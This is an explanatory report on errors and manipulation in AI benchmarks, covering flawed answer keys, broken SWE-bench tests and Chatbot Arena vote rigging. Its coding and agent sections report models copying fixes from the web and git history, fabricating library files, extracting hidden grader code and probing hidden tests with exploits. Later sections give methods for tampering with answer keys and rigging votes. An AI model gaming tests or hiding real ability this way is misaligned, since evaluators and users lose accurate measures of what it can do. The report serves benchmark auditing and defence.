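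Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, measured the effect on real tests. They took fifteen older benchmarks on which models already scored well, mostly using samples of 100 to 300 questions, and gave every question to several leading models. If any model missed a question, a person inspected it, then corrected the answer if it was wrong or deleted the question if it was badly written. One deleted problem mentioned ten stalls in one sentence and twenty in the next. They call the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks because a model should be able to score 100% on them.

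On SVAMP, a set of primary-school word problems, 24 models averaged 18.8 mistakes on 300 questions before the cleaning and 4.3 on the remaining 273 after it. Flaws in the test had caused 77% of their apparent errors. The share was 48% on GSM8K, a harder set of school problems, and more than half on eight of the 14 text benchmarks. On the three sets of program-generated logic puzzles, it was zero for two and 24% for the third.

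Models can still get credit on flawed questions. Vendrow and colleagues put the error rate of GSM8K at 5% in their text, but their table lists 27 flawed questions out of 300, or 9%. After they cleaned the test, the average model made only about five fewer mistakes. Models often gave the expected answer to a badly written question, perhaps because they guessed what its author meant or had seen the answer in training. The formula above is therefore closer to a worst case when the flaw is vague wording.

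Errors in an answer key can also hide a model's weaknesses. Developers tend to retire a benchmark once scores reach about 95% because they assume the remaining errors are the test's fault, so they can miss the ones that are the model's. One 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. On similar problems with a prime number as the answer, it made this mistake 20% of the time.

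### Errors in the hardest tests

Tests written by experts can also contain mistakes, because their questions are harder and fewer people can check them. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions across the sciences and humanities, and developers often cite it as evidence of how well their models reason. The research organization FutureHouse said in the title of a July 2025 announcement that about 30% of HLE's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong (cited in Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *HLE-Verified*).

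Zhai and colleagues checked the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question and its answer, several leading models attempted the question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They found that 668 items needed no change. Two separate teams of experts proposed corrections for items that looked repairable, and an adjudicator settled on one version of each, producing 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 stayed unresolved, often because the experts disagreed or the question left out an assumption.

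One clear error concerned a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye. The answer key placed the damage in the reticular formation, but the nerve's nucleus is in the midbrain. Another correction is easier to dispute. The question was how often a language model would accept words proposed by an identical copy of itself. The original answer was slightly less than always, because of rounding differences in the hardware. The revised answer is "always", but the original may well describe what an engineer would observe.

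Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect scores, so it doesn't follow that 46% of the key was wrong. Zhai and colleagues report that the models gained 30 to 40 points on the items whose question or answer changed, compared with 8 to 11.5 on the full set. If scores on the other items stayed the same, the ratio of these gains suggests that roughly a quarter of the scored items had a changed question or answer.

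| Model | Original exam | Revised exam |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% |

The models' order stayed the same, except that the revision broke a tie. On the changed items alone, though, GPT-5.2 rose from third to first. The faulty key also made the models look overconfident, because it marked some correct answers wrong when the models were sure of them. On the changed items, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate, fell from 63 to 28 after the revision.

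Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Four of the other six models gained more than Qwen3-Max did, so the scores show no sign that the revision favoured it.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 HLE physics questions requiring several steps of reasoning had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. The answer to one question about metal fatigue depended on the maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumed ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, so a model that used it lost the point despite sound reasoning.

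FrontierMath, a set of research-level and advanced student problems from the research organization Epoch AI, had more errors than its makers first thought. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem before release. When Epoch AI arranged second reviews of a random subsample, about one problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, also from Epoch AI, reports that after people checked the flags, the update of 12 June 2026 corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42%.

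That is about eight times the earlier estimate. A plausible reason is that by 2026 models could solve many of these problems, so when several of them disagreed with the answer key, it was a useful sign that the key might be wrong. A mathematician who reviews a problem with its solution in hand may follow the author's reasoning and make the same mistake.

In the hardest tier, the update corrected or removed 19 of 50 problems. If all 19 had wrong answers, a model that answered every problem correctly could have scored at most 62%, and readers would have blamed the model for the missing 38%. All scores rose after the update, but rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's announcements.

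### How few deliberate changes would do the same

Hundreds of accidental errors distorted these tests but mostly left the rankings unchanged. Someone who chooses which answers to change can alter the rankings with far fewer. The most efficient change is to find a question that the leading model gets right and its rival gets wrong, and replace the correct answer in the key with the rival's answer. The leader loses a point and the rival gains one, so d/2 such changes erase a lead of d questions.

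On the cleaned GSM8K, OpenAI's o1 made two mistakes in 274 questions at its highest setting, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o made four. Changing two answers in the key, or 0.7% of it, could reverse their order. On the original HLE, Gemini 3 Pro led Claude Opus 4.6 by about 15 questions per 1,000, so changing eight answers per 1,000 could have put Claude ahead. Zhai and colleagues altered perhaps 30 times as many items without changing that order, because their corrections weren't aimed at either model.

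If a use requires 99% accuracy, six wrong reference answers are enough to fail a model that gets 995 of 1,000 questions right. At the average error rate that Northcutt and colleagues found, a test of this size would already contain about 33 wrong labels, so an auditor who found six more would have little reason to suspect tampering.

Wrong reference answers can also help an honest evaluator. Northcutt and colleagues suggest keeping some corrections secret and looking for models that do well on the old labels but badly on the corrected ones. A model that keeps reproducing arbitrary mistakes in the answer key has probably been fitted to the test.

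### Audits that look only where models fail

Checking only the questions that models miss saves a lot of work, but it can bias the corrected test. In the newsletter example, an auditor who inspected the first filter's ten apparent mistakes would find that all ten were real and conclude that the answer key was correct. If she inspected the second filter's 70 apparent mistakes instead, she would find the 50 wrong labels.

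The bias can also create a lead where none exists. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions contains 100 ambiguous ones, each with two defensible answers. Two equally good models each happen to match the answer key on half of those 100 and get 810 of the other 900 right, so both score 86%. An auditor reviews only the questions the first model missed and deletes the 50 ambiguous ones. The first model still has 860 correct answers, now out of 950, or 90.5%. The second had matched the key on about 25 of the deleted questions, so it drops to 835 out of 950, or 87.9%. Every deletion was justified, but the first model is now 2.6 points ahead. A provider could get this result by reporting only the real benchmark errors that hurt its own model's score.

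Vendrow and colleagues reduced the problem by inspecting every question that at least one of several models got wrong. They still call their error counts a lower bound, because this method misses an ambiguous question if every model's answer matches the key. The ImageNet corrections also relied on a model, a ResNet-50, both to select images for checking and to propose new labels, which may have helped networks that resemble it. Corrections can also introduce errors. When Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their questions with another team's revision of the same benchmark, the two disagreed on one question, where the other team had accidentally replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

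An auditor can avoid the selection problem by drawing questions at random, regardless of how models answered them. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models cope with misleading context, chose its sample of 150 items before the review began and without regard to model responses. The reviewers passed 149 of them. But they belonged to the research group that built the test and assumed the underlying facts were correct, so the result is weak evidence about how many answers in the key are wrong.

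The people who check the answers should also work without seeing the key. For *HEART-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models make decisions that fit a fictional character, three outside experts answered 176 sampled questions with the key hidden. All three agreed with the key on 157. A fourth expert then reviewed the other 19 and approved the existing answer to each. This approval is weaker evidence than the three experts' agreement, because the fourth expert knew the key's answers.

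## Coding and agent benchmarks with broken tests, leaked answers and altered grading

A coding problem can have many correct solutions, so benchmarks usually grade a model's code by running tests on it rather than comparing it with a reference answer. These tests can reject good code or accept bad code. Many coding models also work as agents that run commands, open files and sometimes browse the web over many steps. An agent can come across the answers during the evaluation or change the files that determine its grade.

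### How SWE-bench decides whether code is right

The best-known test of this kind is SWE-bench, which dates from 2023. It has 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Each problem began as an issue, a report that something in the software was wrong or missing, and the project's programmers later resolved it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *UTBoost* (2025) both describe the scoring:

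1. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It doesn't see the tests.
2. It proposes a change to the code, called a patch.
3. The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other set passes on the old code and should still pass, which shows that the patch hasn't broken anything else.
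4. The model gets credit only if every test passes, and its score is the share of problems it solves this way.

The programmers who fixed the issue wrote the tests to check their own change, so other correct fixes sometimes fail them. In one problem, a user of Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, asked for the diagrams to include type hints, which are notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a function named "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, and the tests import that function by name. If a model adds type hints to the diagrams without creating a function of that name, the tests stop with an import error and the model fails. OpenAI uses this problem as its example of a test that rejects correct solutions.

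The opposite mistake turned up in SWE-bench Pro, a later and harder benchmark of the same type. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks for a new cache, which keeps data so that a program doesn't have to fetch it twice. The tests check only what the cache does when something goes wrong, so a model could pass by submitting a cache that never stores anything and always reports that it found nothing.

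### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had already tried to remove coding problems whose tests were unfair. In 2024 it recruited 93 software developers, had three of them review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Most developers of leading models reported their scores on this set. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test.

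OpenAI picked out the 138 problems that one of its models, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked anything they flagged. In February 2026 it reported that at least 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems, had serious flaws. In 49 of them, the tests required details of the original fix, as in the Pyreverse example. In another 26, the tests checked for things the problem description did not specify. One of these came from a patch that fixed three separate faults in a mathematics library. The description covers only one of the faults but the tests cover all three, so models often made the requested fix and still failed. The other seven problems had miscellaneous flaws.

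The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because models often failed them, and unfair tests are a common reason for failing. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of all 500, but the true share is probably higher, since nobody audited the other 362. Like the audits in the last section that checked only the questions models miss, this one would seldom have found tests that accept wrong solutions.

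If the 82 problems were impossible, a flawless model would have scored 83.6%. The best score at the time, 80.9%, was already close to that.

### What the models remembered

OpenAI also found that a model could sometimes pass an unfair test if it had been trained on the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One requires a specific parameter name that the issue doesn't make clear. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django, the web framework involved, had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1. This information could have come from Django's public release notes rather than from the benchmark, and a programmer who knew Django well might recall it too. But it helped GPT-5.2 pass the tests, and a model without it would have had to guess the name.

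To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns per problem to draw out details that could only have come from training. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the file, the function and the four lines that one fix had changed, and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID, reproduced parts of the description and the fix. OpenAI concluded that all the leading models it tested had been trained on at least some of the problems or solutions.

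The evidence is convincing on that point but gives little indication of the size of the effect, because OpenAI didn't publish the number of contaminated problems or how much contamination raised any model's score. GPT-5 also had access to the correct fix while generating questions, so it could have revealed the answer. OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases and manually reviewed the examples it published.

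Unfair tests and contamination distort scores more together than separately. Suppose one model solves 85% of the 418 problems that OpenAI didn't find to be flawed, or about 355, and none of the 82 flawed ones. A second model solves 75% of the 418, or about 313, but also passes 42 of the flawed ones because it has memorized what their tests require. Both models then score about 355, because the flawed problems lower the better model's score and raise the weaker one's.

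OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended that they switch to SWE-bench Pro.

### The replacement had the same faults

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, released SWE-bench Pro in 2025. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages, and the fixes often involve several files. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) described the benchmark as resistant to contamination and reported that top models scored 23%, compared with over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's probing found fewer signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

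The best score on this benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI then audited it too, and reported the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and they judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

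Some of the broken tasks lowered models' scores and others raised them. The engineers flagged 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks mainly because the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The agents flagged only 4.1% mainly for this reason. Most of the other broken tasks had overly strict tests, or descriptions that left out a requirement or misled the model.

These counts make the best score, 80.3%, look odd. If the engineers were right, about 180 tasks were unfair to the model and 551 were fair. The model passed 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 36 of the unfair ones, or at least 26 by the agents' counts. A model can pass an unfair test by a lucky guess, but it can also remember the answer or look it up.

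*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of the full benchmark that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. This is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it excludes tasks that are too easy to pass, so the two figures don't really conflict.

Scale AI then repaired its own benchmark. Dan and colleagues, most of whom work there, published version 2 in October 2026. They used AI agents to find suspicious tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the tasks the agents flagged. If an engineer rewrote a task's description, a colleague who had not seen the original had to solve the new version from the text alone before its release. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89.

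| Fault | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the description doesn't state | 119 | 22 | Good code fails |
| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Good code fails |
| Fault in the grading program or its setup | 228 | 19 | Good code fails |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 | Incomplete code passes |
| Description gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 | Task becomes too easy |
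| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

The 480 repaired tasks are 66% of the benchmark, but that figure overstates how much of it was broken. For 223 of them, the team changed only grading files, often to run fewer irrelevant tests, and many of these changes may not have altered any model's result. The table suggests that false fails were the more common problem. In one project, a correct patch had to update an example file, but the grader then tried and failed to make its own change to the same file, so models were penalised for complete solutions. Two models lost 44 runs to faults like this.

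On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% and the weakest of 11 systems scores 87.2%. Every task has been solved by at least one leading model, which is good evidence that the tasks are now solvable. The results are weaker evidence that the models would do as well on new software, because the projects and their fixes are public and older than the models. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards don't prevent a model from remembering a fix from its training.

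### Answers within reach during the test

A model that can find a fix doesn't need to remember it. SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro use faults that programmers have already repaired, so the answer is usually on GitHub and may also be in the project's own files. Programmers use a system called git to record every change to their code, and the record in some copies given to models contained changes made after the fault was reported, including the fix.

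Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* used an AI auditor to read the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. The auditor found that the model had located the fix on the web and copied it almost exactly in 57% of the attempts, and had taken it from the project's history in another 9%. Of the attempts that passed, 63% had retrieved the answer. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a coding tool and makes its own model, Composer 2.5.

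Jain then removed the history, blocked nearly all internet access and ran the tests again.

| System | Benchmark | Usual access | Restricted access | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
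| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Claude Opus 4.6 also lost less than a point on SWE-bench Pro. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a version with more programming languages, Composer 2.5 leads Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points when the answers are within reach and trails it by 4.5 when they aren't. A buyer comparing the usual scores would have picked the wrong model. NIST had warned in November 2025 that loopholes in a test effectively penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions.

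The scores fell by much less than the amount of copying would suggest. With the usual access, Claude Opus 4.8 passed about 637 tasks and had retrieved the answer in about 400 of them. With restricted access, it passed only about 103 fewer, so it could probably have solved roughly three-quarters of the copied tasks by itself. Dan and colleagues found something similar while preparing version 2. A leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it passed, and it still passed 237 of them (68%) when they blocked the site. They also describe a separate repair of the benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes.

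Cursor has a commercial interest in this result because it prefers its own private benchmark to the public ones. However, its own model's score dropped the most on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the result more credible. The restricted setup may also have made models fail some tasks they would have passed honestly, for example by preventing them from reading documentation. Some of the project copies Jain used were also made before SWE-bench's maintainers removed later changes from the history.

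Jain concludes that newer models copy far more than older ones. The table supports this for the Claude models, but the GPT models generally had smaller gaps. The rate of copying also seems to depend heavily on how the evaluator runs the test. Jain saw more attempts when the model had instructions to work without stopping. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for Claude Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8, the model contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs.

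Models have found the answers to other tests too. NIST mentions that Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers with a search tool, and that performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI's audit because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

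Removing one source of answers often isn't enough. *Avalon-M1* (November 2026) describes tasks used to train a model rather than to test one. After the developers had cleaned the project histories in one collection, the model still fetched the project or its fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. In another collection, the model had found 11 of the 19 fully rewarded solutions over the network. Leaks during training do lasting harm because the reward makes the model more likely to look for answers again, including in later tests.

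*Maco-RL* (2026), also from November, reports that models tested on SWE-bench Verified retrieved fixes from the version history. NIST had described the problem nearly a year earlier. Maco-RL's developers then removed the histories and any spare copies of the finished code. Dan and colleagues went further, allowing a model under test to contact only the computer that runs it. One model disguised a request for a software package as this permitted traffic, and the system blocked the request.

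### Grading that the model can alter

An agent may also be able to access the program that grades it. In April 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reported that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had built an agent solely to get high scores without doing the work, and had run it on eight well-known agent benchmarks. The agent solved no tasks, but it scored 100% on five of the benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use.

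This is the worst case, much like the untrained image classifiers that passed a test on doctored pictures. A system with no ability could score 100% on these benchmarks. But the team was trying to defeat the tests, while ordinary models usually attempt the task, so the result doesn't show that any company's published score was false.

Ordinary models do sometimes tamper with their grading, though. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models' capabilities and risks, found two models doing this in 2025. According to Buntz, it happened in every run on certain tasks where the model could see how the scoring worked. NIST cites researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic who made versions of common benchmarks that could be passed only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

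Tampering also occurred in SWE-bench Pro. When some models couldn't download a software library that a task needed, they made a fake one outside the patch they submitted. Dan and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash had fabricated or edited such files in three tasks, and that two other models had done something similar. These solutions all passed on the machine where the agent had been working, so a grader that used that machine would have counted them as successes. They failed when Dan and colleagues ran the tests on a fresh copy of the project with only the patch applied. The effect was small, since three tasks are less than half a percentage point of Gemini's score.

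The Berkeley team later built a tool that automatically looks for weaknesses in benchmarks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that the tool reached nearly perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, again without solving any tasks. It found 219 flaws. Most affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, and the benchmark-wide flaws caused nearly all the damage.

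Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all the original attacks, but when the attack-finding tool tried again, it found new attacks on most of the benchmarks. One round of repairs cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. After three rounds, that share was below 10% on all four, and the tool could no longer find any attack on two of them, though a more skilful attacker might. The benchmarks that resisted repair tended to run the agent and the grader in the same environment. The researchers argue that such benchmarks need a new design because patching their code won't separate the two.

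They offer benchmark builders a checklist of 30 questions. Its main advice is to keep the grader and the answers where the agent can't reach them, to distrust anything the agent could have written, and to attack the benchmark before releasing it. Dan and colleagues follow the same principle when they grade a patch on a clean copy. This doesn't protect against a fake library that the agent includes in the patch itself, so they also inspect the patches.

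Graders for agents can also fail a model that has done everything right. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* gives an example in which a grader checked for a web page element that the website's owners had since removed, so it marked the agent's correct actions as wrong. A benchmark that relies on live websites can therefore become less accurate even if no one changes the benchmark.

### Three scores for one model

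An evaluator who catches a model cheating still has to decide what to do with the score. METR faced this decision in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release.

METR tests a model on many software tasks, each with an estimate of how long a skilled person would need. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer, and in another it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests.

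METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three rows use the same model and answers. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It falls short of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had put at 16 hours or more. At 71 or 270 hours, it would be far ahead of anything METR had measured. Whether the model appears more capable than its rivals therefore depends on the rule.

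The estimates differ so much partly because they depend heavily on a small number of very long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection would take a person 16 hours or more. Changing a handful of results on the longest tasks shifts the whole estimate. Excluding the cheating removes all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval in the second row extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

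None of the three rules measures how well the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as success assumes that the model would have solved all of those tasks honestly, and counting it as failure assumes that it would have solved none. The results from SWE-bench Pro suggest that both assumptions are wrong, since models could solve about two-thirds to three-quarters of the tasks on which they had copied the answer. METR's tasks are different, though, and a model may be more likely to cheat on a task that it can't do. It is better to close the loophole and run the task again, as Jain and Dan and colleagues did. There is still a good argument for METR's usual rule when deciding whether to trust the model with real work, because a repaired program that only appears to work is useless to the person who asked for it.

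The lowest figure also depends on METR having noticed the cheating, because any attempt it missed counts as an honest success in all three rows. Cheating is hard to identify even with a full record of what the agent did. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, a paper from September 2026, looks at passes that agents seem not to have earned. In some cases the cheating is clear, as when an agent asked for the exact source of the test file it was supposed to write. Other cases are not cheating at all. One flagged agent had produced work that functioned but didn't meet the grading criteria, because the task and its grader didn't match. Another claimed that an article confirmed its answer when it had received only the opening words of the page, which looks more like carelessness or invention than an attack on the test.

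METR decided that none of its three figures was a robust measurement. To judge whether the model was dangerous, it relied instead on scores from other benchmarks and the long-term trend in what models can do. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. That judgment seems reasonable, but it provides a different kind of assurance from the one the test was meant to give. OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, supplied the benchmark scores, and METR could not publish its account until OpenAI had reviewed and approved it. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result of the review.

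## Public votes that raise or lower a chatbot's ranking

Chatbot Arena, the best-known ranking of chatbots, relies on public votes, so it has no answer key or grading program to corrupt. Visitors to its website read two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. The site started in 2023 at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became LMArena. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), Willison wrote that people were evaluating billions of dollars of investment by its scores. A company therefore has a lot to gain from a high rank, and anyone with a web browser can vote.

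### From votes to a ranking

In a "battle", as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes it, a visitor types a prompt and the site picks two models to answer it. The visitor sees the answers side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B", and can vote for either one, call it a tie or reject both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so that nobody can judge a model by its reputation. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a paper by the site's operators, reports an early analysis of 240,000 votes, which found that the crowd agreed well with expert raters.

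A simple win rate would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each chatbot a score R and estimates the chance that A beats B as

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A chatbot has a 50% chance of winning a vote against one with an equal score, and about a 91% chance if it leads by 400 points. A program looks for the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

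With only two models and no ties, the fitted rating gap is 400 × log₁₀(wins/losses). Suppose A has won 1,010 of 2,000 battles against B. Its lead is 400 × log₁₀(1,010/990), or about 3.5 points, and an attacker could put B first with 21 extra votes. The 95% margin of error on that lead is about 15 points, so the honest votes did not establish which model people preferred. If A had won 1,100 battles, it would lead by about 35 points, and the attacker would need 201 votes.

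Votes can also change a model's rank through battles it takes no part in. Suppose models A and B have never met, but each has fought 1,000 battles against model C. A won 600 of them and B won 610, so B leads A by about 7 points. An attacker can put A ahead with 26 votes for A over C, or with 17 votes for C over B. The second method takes fewer votes because B has only 390 losses, so one more loss changes its ratio of wins to losses by more than one more win changes A's.

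### Recognising an anonymous model

To rig a vote, the attacker has to know which model wrote which answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), some of whom run Chatbot Arena, tested two ways of finding out. The first was to ask the model "Who are you?", which identified each model they list more than 90% of the time, though often only by family name ("Llama"). However, Chatbot Arena already discards votes on answers that mention a model's name.

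The second way to identify a model was by the patterns in its answers. For each prompt, the researchers collected 50 answers from the target model and 50 from other models, and trained a simple classifier on how often each word appeared. With well-chosen prompts, the classifier was right more than 95% of the time for most of the 22 models, compared with 50% for guessing. Using only the length of an answer, accuracy was still 63% to 78%. A provider can recognise its own model more easily, by logging every answer the model produces and looking for a match.

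If the target appears in only one or two battles out of 100, a detector with 95% accuracy and a 5% false alarm rate would raise more false alarms than correct ones. Most of the vote counts that Huang, Nasr and colleagues report are about 1.5% of the prompts submitted, roughly how often the target would appear by chance, so the counts seem to leave out votes that the attacker would cast on false alarms. Those votes would do little for the target, but they would give the site more suspicious activity to examine.

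### Votes that promote a weak model

The researchers ran all the attacks described here on copies of past votes, not on the live site. Huang, Nasr and colleagues used about 1.67 million votes. Their attacker votes for the model she wants to promote when she detects it and otherwise doesn't vote. Raising Llama-13B, the lowest-ranked model they considered, from 129th place to 125th took 381 votes, and the attacker had to submit about 24,000 prompts to find enough battles that included it. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes and 206,000 prompts.

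An attacker who votes only when her own model appears spends most of her time waiting. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that votes in every battle instead. For each battle, a program tries every possible vote, recalculates the scores, and picks the vote that most helps the target model against the one ranked just above it. In tests on six models with an average rank of 92nd, 20,000 votes raised the target by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 when the attacker voted only in the target's battles. The target rose 5 places even when it never appeared in a battle.

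This attacker knew every model's name, but a real attacker would have to guess. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, Min and colleagues used a classifier that identified the right model about 79% of the time. An attacker with the full voting history raised a model by an average of 5 places, and one who could see only the public scores raised it by 3. The classifier also worked on answers collected from the real site, recognising 22 to 30 out of every 30.

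Leading models were harder to move up the ranking. When Min and colleagues repeated the idealised attack on 22 other models, many of them near the top, the average gain was about 2 places. GPT-4o mini stayed fourth whatever the attacker did. Rigged votes can make a mediocre model look somewhat better, but these simulations give little reason to think that 20,000 such votes could make a poor model look like the best.

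### Votes that demote a stronger rival

Min and colleagues write that rigging could also lower a model's rank, but all of their experiments raise one. Huang, Nasr and colleagues tested both raising and lowering. Their attacker moved the top model, a version of ChatGPT-4o, down to second place with 557 votes, which took 35,000 prompts, and to fifth with 1,315 votes, which took 82,000.

The table compares the two ways of getting a model past the one directly above it.

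| Places swapped | Votes to promote the lower model | Votes to demote the upper model | Genuine votes held (lower / upper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 696 | 557 | 20,071 / 14,514 |
| 2nd and 3rd | 903 | 454 | 77,509 / 20,071 |
| 3rd and 4th | 1,236 | 3,125 | 19,307 / 77,509 |
| 4th and 5th | 322 | 163 | 47,703 / 19,307 |

In every row, the model with fewer genuine votes is easier to attack, because each rigged vote makes up a larger share of its record. A rival is therefore most exposed just after its release, when it has few votes. The site also tends to show new models more often, so the attacker doesn't have to wait as long for the rival to appear.

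### What the defences cost an attacker

Huang, Nasr and colleagues add up the attacker's costs as

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector

where N is the number of actions, m is the number that the site allows per account, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Without defences, one account is enough and each action is almost free, so the detector is the main expense. It cost at most $2.20 per prompt, or $440 for 200 prompts.

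Limiting the number of prompts per account makes the first term larger. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to fourth took 18,000 prompts, so a limit of 100 per account would force the attacker to open 180 accounts. If the site requires a login, each account needs its own email address or phone number. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, make the second term larger.

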